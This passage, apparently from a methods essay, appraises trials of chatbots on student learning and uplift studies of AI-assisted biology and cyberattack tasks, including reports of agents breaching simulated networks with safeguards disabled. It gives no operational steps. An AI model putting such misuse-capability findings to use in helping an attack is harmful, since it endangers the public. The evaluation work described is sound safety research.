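| Had it do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage had disappeared. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this result doesn't establish that using AI as a tutor teaches students and using it as a writer doesn't. Those who had it write may have already been less interested in the topic, and they spent 15% less time on the task. Contractor and Reyes call the comparison descriptive for this reason.

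The last row also describes only about six or seven students, probably, since about 105 could use AI, around 70 did, and the row covers 9% of those users. Their −0.24 on the later test has a p-value of 0.54. The students who did both had the highest scores on both tests, which doesn't fit the simple story that any delegation harms learning.

Experiments that assign students to different ways of using the same AI tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six:

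| What researchers gave one group | Effect on later test scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
| Instructions to the chatbot to withhold answers (the Turkish trial) | +0.18 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor with built-in support, instead of ChatGPT | No detectable difference |
| Different written guidance | No gain, although students pasted in fewer questions |

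Four of the six comparisons showed a benefit, though its size varied greatly. This is fairly good evidence that students learn more from a chatbot when something steers them towards thinking for themselves. But all six compare one way of using AI with another, and the better way may still be no better than using no AI. In the Turkish trial, for example, the gain of 0.18 only brought students back to about the level of the control group.

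### Tutors that withhold answers

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* that tutors that withhold answers can still teach very differently. They took 150 moments when chemistry students got stuck and replayed them to three versions of an AI tutor. With basic instructions, the tutor gave away the answer in 50.7% of its replies. When told not to give direct answers, it asked a question every time. With detailed instructions on guiding students, it varied its replies to suit the situation.

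In 1,260 real sessions with the third version, students got the next step right 28.1% of the time after the tutor repeated a question that had already failed, compared with 39.8% when it addressed their mistake. The replies were not randomly assigned, so the students who received each kind may have differed. Still, the result suggests that a tutor that keeps asking questions and never gives answers can teach badly.

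A trial in five UK secondary schools found a similar problem and dealt with it through human supervision. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor checked every message. The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. They most often made changes to adjust the pacing, because pupils lost patience with too many questions.

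The researchers then looked at how often pupils correctly answered the first question on the next topic:

| Help on the previous topic | Correct on the next topic |
|---|---|
| Written hint | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage was 10 points over hints and 5.5 points over human tutors, but the interval for the second figure runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The trial supports the claim that supervised AI tutoring works better than written hints on this platform. It can't show what LearnLM would do without supervision. Google and Eedi also both have an interest in a good result.

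Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor built on research about teaching outperformed active learning in a university physics class. Outperforming good teaching is stronger evidence for their tutor than outperforming a textbook would be, but we can infer little from it about ordinary chatbots. Students could also choose how long to spend on the task, so the result reflects both how much they learned per hour and how long they worked.

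### Nineteen universities and 33 kinds of tool

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They recruited 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which would wait a term.

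The instructors built 33 kinds of tool. Some coached students with questions, some generated practice exams, and others played a sceptical investor or a demanding executive. A typical class used AI for three teaching purposes.

Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised exams and compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor:

effect = (change in classes with the tools) − (change in classes without them)

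The researchers estimated that exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) when they analysed individual students' scores, and by 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) when they analysed class averages. They detected no effect on students' engagement or satisfaction.

The intervals are wide for such a large study. The learning results cover 4,768 of the 7,200 students, and the researchers randomized classes, so the number of classes limits the precision. If they had randomized that many students individually, the standard error would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.13. They also left out ten class-terms (one class in one term) because students could have used AI in the exams. The exclusion is sensible, since AI help would have inflated the scores, but they had not planned it in advance, so it deserves some caution.

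### Does the new trial contradict the old ones?

Li and colleagues write that their positive results "contradict the negative estimates" in other major studies, including the Turkish trial. Two estimates contradict each other only if they are estimates of the same thing, and these trials differ on all five questions that anyone making a claim about learning has to answer.

| | Turkish school, GPT Base | Middlebury College | 19 universities |
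|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-4 chatbot that gave answers | Ordinary ChatGPT | 33 kinds of tool designed by instructors |
| Users | High-school students | Undergraduates | Undergraduate and graduate students |
| Task | Practising maths problems | Studying a topic and writing an essay | Taking a whole course |
| Comparison | Textbook and notes | The web without AI | The same course without the new tools |
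| Outcome | Exam in the same session | Tests at once and a week later | Supervised course exams |
| Effect (standard deviations) | −0.20 | +0.28, then +0.21 | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The control groups also differed in their access to AI. The Turkish control group had none during practice. Li and colleagues required each tool to go beyond the AI that students were already using, so their control group could presumably use ChatGPT at home as usual. Their trial therefore measured what a specially designed tool adds to ordinary AI use.

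GPT Tutor resembles the instructors' tools more than GPT Base does, since most of the instructors also made students attempt problems before seeing answers. Its effect was −0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.11 to +0.08. The lower end of Li and colleagues' interval overlaps with this one, and a term of use could easily have a larger effect than four sessions. So the new trial contradicts "AI always harms learning" but is compatible with everything the Turkish trial found.

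Li and colleagues think their tools worked because instructors designed them for their own students, whereas earlier researchers imposed one tool on everybody. This may be right, but the trial did not test it, because no class was randomly assigned a standard chatbot or a centrally designed tutor for comparison.

The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell which designs worked. If half the classes had used coaching tools and the other half role-play, the difference between the two effects would have had a standard error of about 0.26. The trial could then have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is more than twice the average effect. Some of the 33 kinds may have done nothing, or even harm, so a university that copies one of them shouldn't expect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence is better for copying the whole policy,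 which was to recruit willing instructors, give them technical support and let them design their own tools.

### The chatbot or the teaching?

Extra practice may explain some of the gain at the 19 universities. When students said what they liked about the tools, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation. Instructors could also have handed out more practice questions on paper, but the trial had no comparison group that got them.

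Education researchers have argued about this problem for decades. In 1983, Richard Clark claimed that media such as television and computers don't affect learning by themselves. When a new medium seems to help, he argued, it is usually because it came with better teaching. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that media have distinct capabilities that can improve learning when teachers combine them with suitable methods.

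For example, suppose a chatbot comments on one group's drafts while another group gets no comments. If the first group learns to write better, Clark would say this only shows that feedback works, which we already knew. Kozma could answer that no school can pay a teacher to comment on every draft late at night. Both have a point, but about different claims. The trial would support "students who got feedback from a chatbot learned more than students who got none", which may be all a school needs to know before buying the chatbot, but not "feedback from a chatbot is better than feedback from a teacher".

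Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, apply this debate to chatbots. They say that researchers have to answer three questions before anyone can interpret an effect:

1. What exactly did the group with ChatGPT do?
2. What did the control group do?
3. Does the outcome measure learning?

They checked some of the experiments behind a well-known meta-analysis and found that only a small minority answered all three properly.

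### Two very large averages

That meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues (2025), combined 62 studies and found that ChatGPT improved learning and related outcomes by an average of 0.70 standard deviations. Wang and Fan (2025) combined 51 studies and reported 0.87 for learning performance, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomized trials of other educational programmes.

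The two averages don't confirm each other as much as they seem to, because 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles were also in Deng and colleagues' review. The journal also retracted Wang and Fan's article on 22 April 2026, after its editors found discrepancies that reduced their confidence in the analysis and conclusions, so the article no longer counts as evidence.

In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) examined the original studies one by one to check whether the ChatGPT and control groups were comparable.

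| Comparisons between ChatGPT and a control group | In Deng and colleagues | In Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons examined | 63 | 46 |
| Both groups had matching teaching methods | 11 | 4 |
| Teaching methods differed | 19 | 17 |
| Too little information to tell | 33 | 25 |
| ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT in the final test | 7 | 8 |

When the teaching methods differed, the difference nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group, which might get feedback or help with problems that the control group didn't get. The final tests that allowed ChatGPT are even harder to defend as measures of learning. In one study, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. This comparison shows that ChatGPT can translate, but it doesn't answer the question in the title of Deng and colleagues' article, "Does ChatGPT enhance learning?"

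Lawson and colleagues removed those tests, along with measures such as motivation, which left 41 comparisons from Deng and colleagues that directly tested learning. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 of them. Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the two groups had the same teaching methods, practice and study time in only one of those 27.

The audit doesn't prove that ChatGPT failed to help in the other 26. In 15 of them, the articles left out necessary information, and the groups may have been comparable. Lawson and colleagues' standard suits the question of what ChatGPT adds by itself, and a school buying a whole package could reasonably use a looser one. But the school would still need to know what was in the package, and in about a third of the comparisons the researchers labeled the control group without describing what it did.

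Publication bias is a separate problem, because an average of published studies will be too high if researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. If a chatbot had no effect, many researchers each tested it on 50 students, and only significantly positive results were published, the published studies would show an average gain of about 0.66 standard deviations. The real literature isn't that selective, since nine of the 41 direct tests found no significant difference, but the example shows that small studies can produce a large average gain even when there is no effect.

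*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyses Wang and Fan's results. After the adjustment, the effects shrink greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappears, so those studies don't settle whether ChatGPT helps. The adjustment can't correct for an unfair comparison or a test that students took with ChatGPT open.

Some reviews have looked for features that explain why effects differ. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant differences by subject, AI platform or model version, and interprets this as a sign that effects varied little between these groups. But these may be the wrong categories, since GPT Base and GPT Tutor would match on all three even though their effects on the exam were quite different.

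Contractor and Reyes calculate a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is more believable than 0.70 or 0.87, but it still averages over both customized tutors and ordinary chatbots, and some control groups got no help while others got good teaching. A prediction interval for the effect at another school could include harm.

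### Claims at three levels of generality

The most useful trial that hasn't been run would give school-age students several current models and randomly vary whether each model gives complete answers. It would also include a group without AI, and test everyone without AI some weeks later. Detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations between students who get complete answers from the chatbot and students who don't would take about 970 students in total across those two groups, or more if the researchers randomized whole classes. Until someone runs this trial, the evidence supports some claims much better than others.

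| Level | Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in general | "Chatbots harm learning" | No. Students allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT at Middlebury scored higher on a test without it. |
| Chatbots in general | "Chatbots greatly improve learning" | No. The large averages depend on comparisons that were mostly unmatched or poorly described. |
| A kind of chatbot or use | "Students learn more when a chatbot steers them towards doing their own thinking" | Mostly. Four of six experiments found this, with gains of very different sizes. |
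| A kind of chatbot or use | "Tutors that withhold answers are better than no AI" | Not yet. GPT Tutor made no detectable difference, and LearnLM had human supervisors. |
| A kind of chatbot or use | "AI tools that instructors design for their own courses raise exam scores" | Yes, for volunteer instructors in applied subjects, although only one trial has tested it. |
| One version in one setting | "GPT Base lowered same-day maths exam scores by 17% in a Turkish high school" | Yes, although the model was often wrong and is now old. |
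| One version in one setting | "GPT Tutor did little harm in the same school" | Yes. A loss of more than about 3 points out of 100 is unlikely. |
| One version in one setting | "Access to ChatGPT helped Middlebury students remember more a week later" | Probably, but the result could be due to chance. |

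## Working through the evidence that AI increases misuse

Claims about misuse can be as general as claims about learning. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Studies measuring how much models help people have found very different effects. In one trial published in early 2026, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In another trial, with models of the same generation, novices with LLMs finished the work slightly less often.

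### Written answers and laboratory work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found the large gain. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both good and harm. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to do longer coding tasks with or without LLMs. Most did just one task.

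The laboratory trial appears in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them five hands-on tasks, done with harmless materials, that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Participants got goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

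| | Written tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers |
| Comparison | The internet without LLMs | The internet without LLMs |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 39 sessions of four hours |
| Outcome | Accuracy of answers | Completing three core tasks |
| Result | 4.16 times as accurate with LLMs (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2% completed them with LLMs and 6.6% without |

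The systems, users and comparison conditions were similar, so the results most likely differed because the trials used different tasks and measured different outcomes. Together, the two trials support a claim such as "Mid-2025 LLMs improved novices' answers to biology questions much more than their laboratory work", but neither measured the risk of an attack.

The ratio of 4.16 also sounds more impressive than the underlying accuracy. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, novices got about 5% right without LLMs and 17% with them. (Those percentages give a ratio of only 3.4, so the published one presumably comes from a statistical model.) A gain of 12 percentage points is still large, but novices got most answers wrong even with LLMs.

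Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time. The study also sampled tasks better than people. Ten participants did all the work on six of the eight problem sets, and their habits may not be typical of novices.

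### A trial with nine successes

In the laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting far more successes, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% with the internet and 27% with LLMs. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would still have been only 73%.

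After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses partial pooling across the tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. The model estimates that LLMs would make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The estimated probability that they helped at all is about 86%.

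The claim that LLMs did not help novices in the laboratory is therefore too strong. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes more cautiously that there was probably no large effect, which is reasonable if "large" means at least a threefold increase. The upper end of the laboratory interval is also almost exactly the lower end of the interval for the written tasks, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the two trials.

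The LLM group did better on measures of partial progress and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. On the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without. Those who succeeded with LLMs did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates has a p-value of 0.059, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test would give a value about twice as high. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests.

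The trial did not detect any variation in the effect on cell culture with participants' reasoning ability, experience of biology, experience of LLMs or use of YouTube. Too few people completed the other tasks to test them usefully for such variation. Even for cell culture, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 44 percentage points between the effects in two equal groups, according to the formula for interactions in the section on measuring differences. The average effect was less than a third of that. The trial also couldn't show whether LLMs help experienced people more, because the researchers recruited only novices.

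### Why the novices failed

Many readers took the laboratory result as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, meaning practical know-how that is hard to put into words. On this view, a chatbot can explain a procedure, but a beginner will still get it wrong in the lab. The original data seemed to support this. In the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the LLM group requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded.

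Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work with the research groups SecureBio and RAND, reexamined this task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants whom the original researchers had counted as requesting the right DNA fragments had also requested several others, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis is based on the fragments participants used in their last attempt.

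| LLM group, DNA assembly task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |
| Failures that happened despite a workable plan | 44 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

So in most of the failures, 31 of 48, the person had a plan that could not have worked but could have been fixed at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12.

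That is probably an optimistic estimate, because the 29 people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of those 29 failed. Rodriguez and colleagues chose a step where they expected LLMs to be useful, so their result may not apply to the other tasks. Even so, the reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier. It also suggests that the trial's small effect is a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

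Some of the disagreement comes from the term "tacit knowledge", which covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the need for manual skill is a weak barrier to misuse, while the need for diagnostic skill is a real one. The cell culture result fits this view, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be hard for beginners.

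Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have analyzed images of their cells or equipment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. However, participants who used LLMs more did not succeed more often at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

### Smaller and larger trials

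In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees without laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the chatbot made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three, but its own counts add up to two.

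Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical power, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. While preparing their study, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button, a problem that a larger trial could easily miss if it recorded only success and failure. But detailed notes can't be used to estimate how many more people would succeed with a chatbot, which is what a company or regulator usually needs to know. The reanalysis of the larger trial worked well because it had both a randomized comparison and detailed records.

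The pilot and the larger trial also had opposite problems with difficulty. The Los Alamos researchers thought their task was too easy to reveal uplift, because people without AI could mostly do it, though experts helped them when they got stuck. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Hong and colleagues' core tasks met that standard, but hardly anyone completed them with AI either. A series of increasingly difficult tasks would be safer than one very hard task, because at least some of them would probably show a difference.

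By mid-2026, researchers had published at least eleven trials that compared people with and without AI on biology tasks. In most of them, participants worked on written questions or plans. Many trials were too small to detect a moderate effect, and the few laboratory trials enrolled novices. The results are hard to combine because some participants used public products that refused requests, others used versions with fewer safeguards, and researchers scored the work in different ways.

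Better trials may be more affordable than they seem. According to METR's essay on the Active Site trial, it cost $1.9 million, less than a leading biology benchmark. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, so a company could not have waited for the results before each release. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmarks are still a good guide, but says this would work only for releases that a company can reverse, which excludes downloadable models.

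### A cyber trial with two levels of skill

AI might help novices more with cyberattacks, because these need no laboratory. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three series of hacking challenges, each representing a complete attack. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

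The effects on completing a whole series were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder series, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. This is weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between the two groups. If they were about the same size and roughly half of the participants finished, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 16 points.

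Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These ratios weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have made the average finisher with AI look slower.

The most useful finding may be that AI helped novices most on the first questions of each series. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to continue. In real life, this could increase the number of people who attempt an attack, as well as the share who succeed.

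The models' safeguards were part of the intervention. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and the refusals slowed them down. The estimates therefore apply to public products as they were at the time, whereas the laboratory trial tested models without safety classifiers. A difference between the two trials' results could come from the safeguards rather than from the subject, biology or hacking.

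### When the AI does the whole task

Within months, the cyber trial's results no longer described what novices could do with AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. In the original trial, people had a chatbot and up to eight hours, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a program got stuck.

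The latest models can also attack better-protected networks. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately built any way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier leading model from OpenAI, failed every time, so whether "AI can break into a well-protected network" is true depends on the model.

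These runs do not show how the models would perform against a real company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public products. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but by the rule of 3 ÷ n, its true failure rate on this network could be as high as about 25%. Twelve runs on one network are also little evidence of how success varies between networks.

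When an agent needs only a goal from its user, everyone who uses it has about the same chance of success. Uplift then becomes:

uplift for a person = the agent's success rate − the person's success rate without AI

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts. A novice who would succeed 1% of the time without it gains 89 percentage points, and an expert who would succeed 70% of the time gains 20. The gains differ only because the two people started with different skills. Researchers could have predicted both gains from the agent's success rate and earlier data on how often people succeed without it, so a new trial with hundreds of participants would add little.

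Researchers can check whether a person's skill still matters for a task by comparing people who use the AI with the AI alone, and skilled users with unskilled ones. If neither comparison shows a difference, skill no longer matters. This may already be true for written biology questions, since Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs alone often did better than novices using them. It is clearly true for the challenges in the RAND trial. Somebody still has to do laboratory work, so uplift to a person remains important to measure there.

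For hacking by agents, a more useful measure is the expected number of successful attacks, which is the number of runs multiplied by the success rate per run against defended targets. One person can start many runs, so an average per person would miss much of the increase. Time and cost also matter. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. A person still decides to attack and chooses the target, and a company can still refuse to serve them.

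Some companies already judge cyber risk this way. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above "High", depends on what a model can do against well-protected systems without human intervention, or when given only a broad goal, rather than on how much it helps a novice. These tests still do not measure how much AI helps defenders. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests would cost more and their results would depend on how good the defenders are.

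### Adding up risk over groups of people

A model's abilities are only part of the risk from misuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment also has to consider whether attackers will adopt a model and how much damage they could do. These factors differ greatly between groups of people, so the expected harm is a sum over groups:

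expected harm = sum over groups of (number of people × chance that a person tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success)

If the participants in an uplift trial represent the whole population, the average effect on the chance of success weights each group by its size. Expected harm also weights each group by how likely its members are to try and how much harm they could do. The two weightings are often similar for learning, because one student's exam score counts about as much as another's, but they can differ by a factor of thousands for catastrophic misuse.

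In an invented example, a country has three groups of people who could attempt a biological attack, and each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year.

| Group | People | Expected attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Deaths per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1,000 |
| People with some training | 20,000 | 0.2 | 2% | 12% | 1,000 |
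| Experts | 500 | 0.005 | 30% | 40% | 10,000 |

Averaged over everyone, AI raises the chance that an attempt would succeed from about 0.15% to 0.37%, a gain of 0.22 percentage points. But the expected number of deaths nearly doubles:

| Group | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| People with some training | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| Experts | 15 | 20 | 5 |
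| Total | 29 | 56 | 27 |

People with some training are 2% of the population and account for about three-quarters of the increase. A trial that enrolled 1,000 people at random would include about 20 of them and probably no experts. It would almost certainly find no significant effect, and a newspaper might report that AI doesn't help people carry out attacks.

A study would need about 8,000 people in each condition to detect the average effect, but only about 100 in each to detect the effect among people with some training, because their gain is much larger. Researchers studying catastrophic misuse should recruit more people from the groups that could contribute most to the harm, for the same reason that evaluators sample rare but severe uses more heavily.

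This correction matters less for less severe kinds of misuse. If thousands of fraudsters send similar scam emails and cause similar losses, AI's average effect on a fraudster is a fairly good guide to its total effect, as long as AI doesn't change how many people become fraudsters or how many emails they send.

The sum also shows why a large effect in a trial may mean a smaller increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would double their estimate of the chance of an outbreak caused by people if a future version of the laboratory trial found that LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed. This doubling would follow if people like the trial's participants accounted for a quarter of the existing risk and AI changed nothing else. The total would then be 0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2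 times the original risk. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but converting any trial result into a change in risk requires assumptions of this kind.

### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about which group to study first. The main argument for starting with novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill a great many people if given the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. A model that let ordinary people carry out an attack would therefore give hundreds of dangerous people an ability they had lacked. Experts may also gain less from AI, because they can already do much of the work.

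The argument for studying experts is that they will be able to use a new model's abilities sooner than novices can. They know what to ask, notice wrong answers and can carry out good advice. If a company waits until novices succeed in a trial before it strengthens its safeguards, the model may already have been helping more skilled people for a long time. Past attackers were often not novices. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

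The calculation counts potential attackers but leaves out their chance of success. If each of the 300 novices had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected number of successes would be 0.03. If the experts had a 30% chance, their 0.2 potential attackers would produce 0.06, twice as many. But a model that raised novices' chance to 1 in 100 would bring their expected successes to 3, far more than experts could add. Novices could therefore replace experts as the bigger concern as models become more helpful.

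The earlier example with three groups is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If experts were ten times as likely to try, they would account for 50 of the 72 extra deaths. If AI instead raised novices' chance of success by a full percentage point, novices would account for 100 of the 125 extra deaths. Trials can improve the estimates of success, but researchers must rely on intelligence work, criminal records and a small number of past attacks to estimate how many people in each group want to cause harm.

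The evidence on experts doesn't settle the disagreement. In a trial that OpenAI published in 2024, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for the accuracy of their written answers than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a written planning task with AI and 0.37 without it, although reviewers did not consider even the best plan fully workable. Both companies tested their own models, and neither trial included laboratory work.

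Laboratory trials with experts would be much harder to run. METR's essay points out that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work would need stricter oversight. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. Researchers could address this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and comparing the results. But they would need pairs of equally difficult tasks, and what an expert learned from the AI in one task could improve her work on the next.

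People between novices and senior scientists, such as biology graduates with a year of laboratory experience, would be more practical to study first. They are easier to recruit than senior scientists, and because they already know the basic techniques, a trial would be less likely to end with almost no successes. They also vastly outnumber senior scientists and may have specific gaps in their knowledge that a chatbot can fill.

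## Wording a claim and judging someone else's

Researchers who have measured an effect can still generalize far beyond their evidence with one careless sentence. For example, someone who needs a short title for a trial of one chatbot in one school might write "Chatbots harm learning."

### Sentences that don't say how many

"Chatbots harm learning" is a generic, a sentence about a kind of thing without specifying how many of its members it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example that "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black, as "all" or "most" would.

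The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie pointed out that people accept some generic claims that are true of very few members of a group. They accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", for example, although about 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it. She argues that we readily generalize from a few cases when the property is dangerous. This is sensible with mosquitoes, because ignoring an infected one is much worse than avoiding a harmless one.

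"Chatbots cause harm" would sound true even if only one conversation in 100,000 ended with somebody getting hurt. A developer couldn't refute it by pointing to the other 99,999, just as uninfected mosquitoes don't refute the sentence about West Nile virus. "Chatbots help people" also sounds true, and the two sentences are compatible.

Readers also tend to assume that a generic covers more cases than people require before accepting it. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe experiments by Cimpian and colleagues about invented creatures called lorches. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" when fewer than half of lorches had them, but when given only the sentence, they inferred that more than 90% did. Similarly, a researcher who knows of a few harmful conversations may write a generic that makes readers imagine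 thousands.

### How readers interpret general claims

Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 1,150 psychology journal articles and found generic language in the summaries of 89%, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings* (2019). Most of the articles did not report participants' race, income or language background. DeJesus (2020) adds in *How scientists communicate* that small studies used generics as often as large ones, so readers could not infer a study's sample size from how broadly its claims were worded.

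In three further experiments with 1,578 people, DeJesus and colleagues compared generics with narrower versions of the same findings. For example, they compared the generic claim that people with dysphoria "are less sensitive to positive information" with the claim that "some people" with dysphoria "were" less sensitive, "under certain circumstances". Participants judged the findings more important when they read the generics, so researchers who word their results precisely may get less attention.

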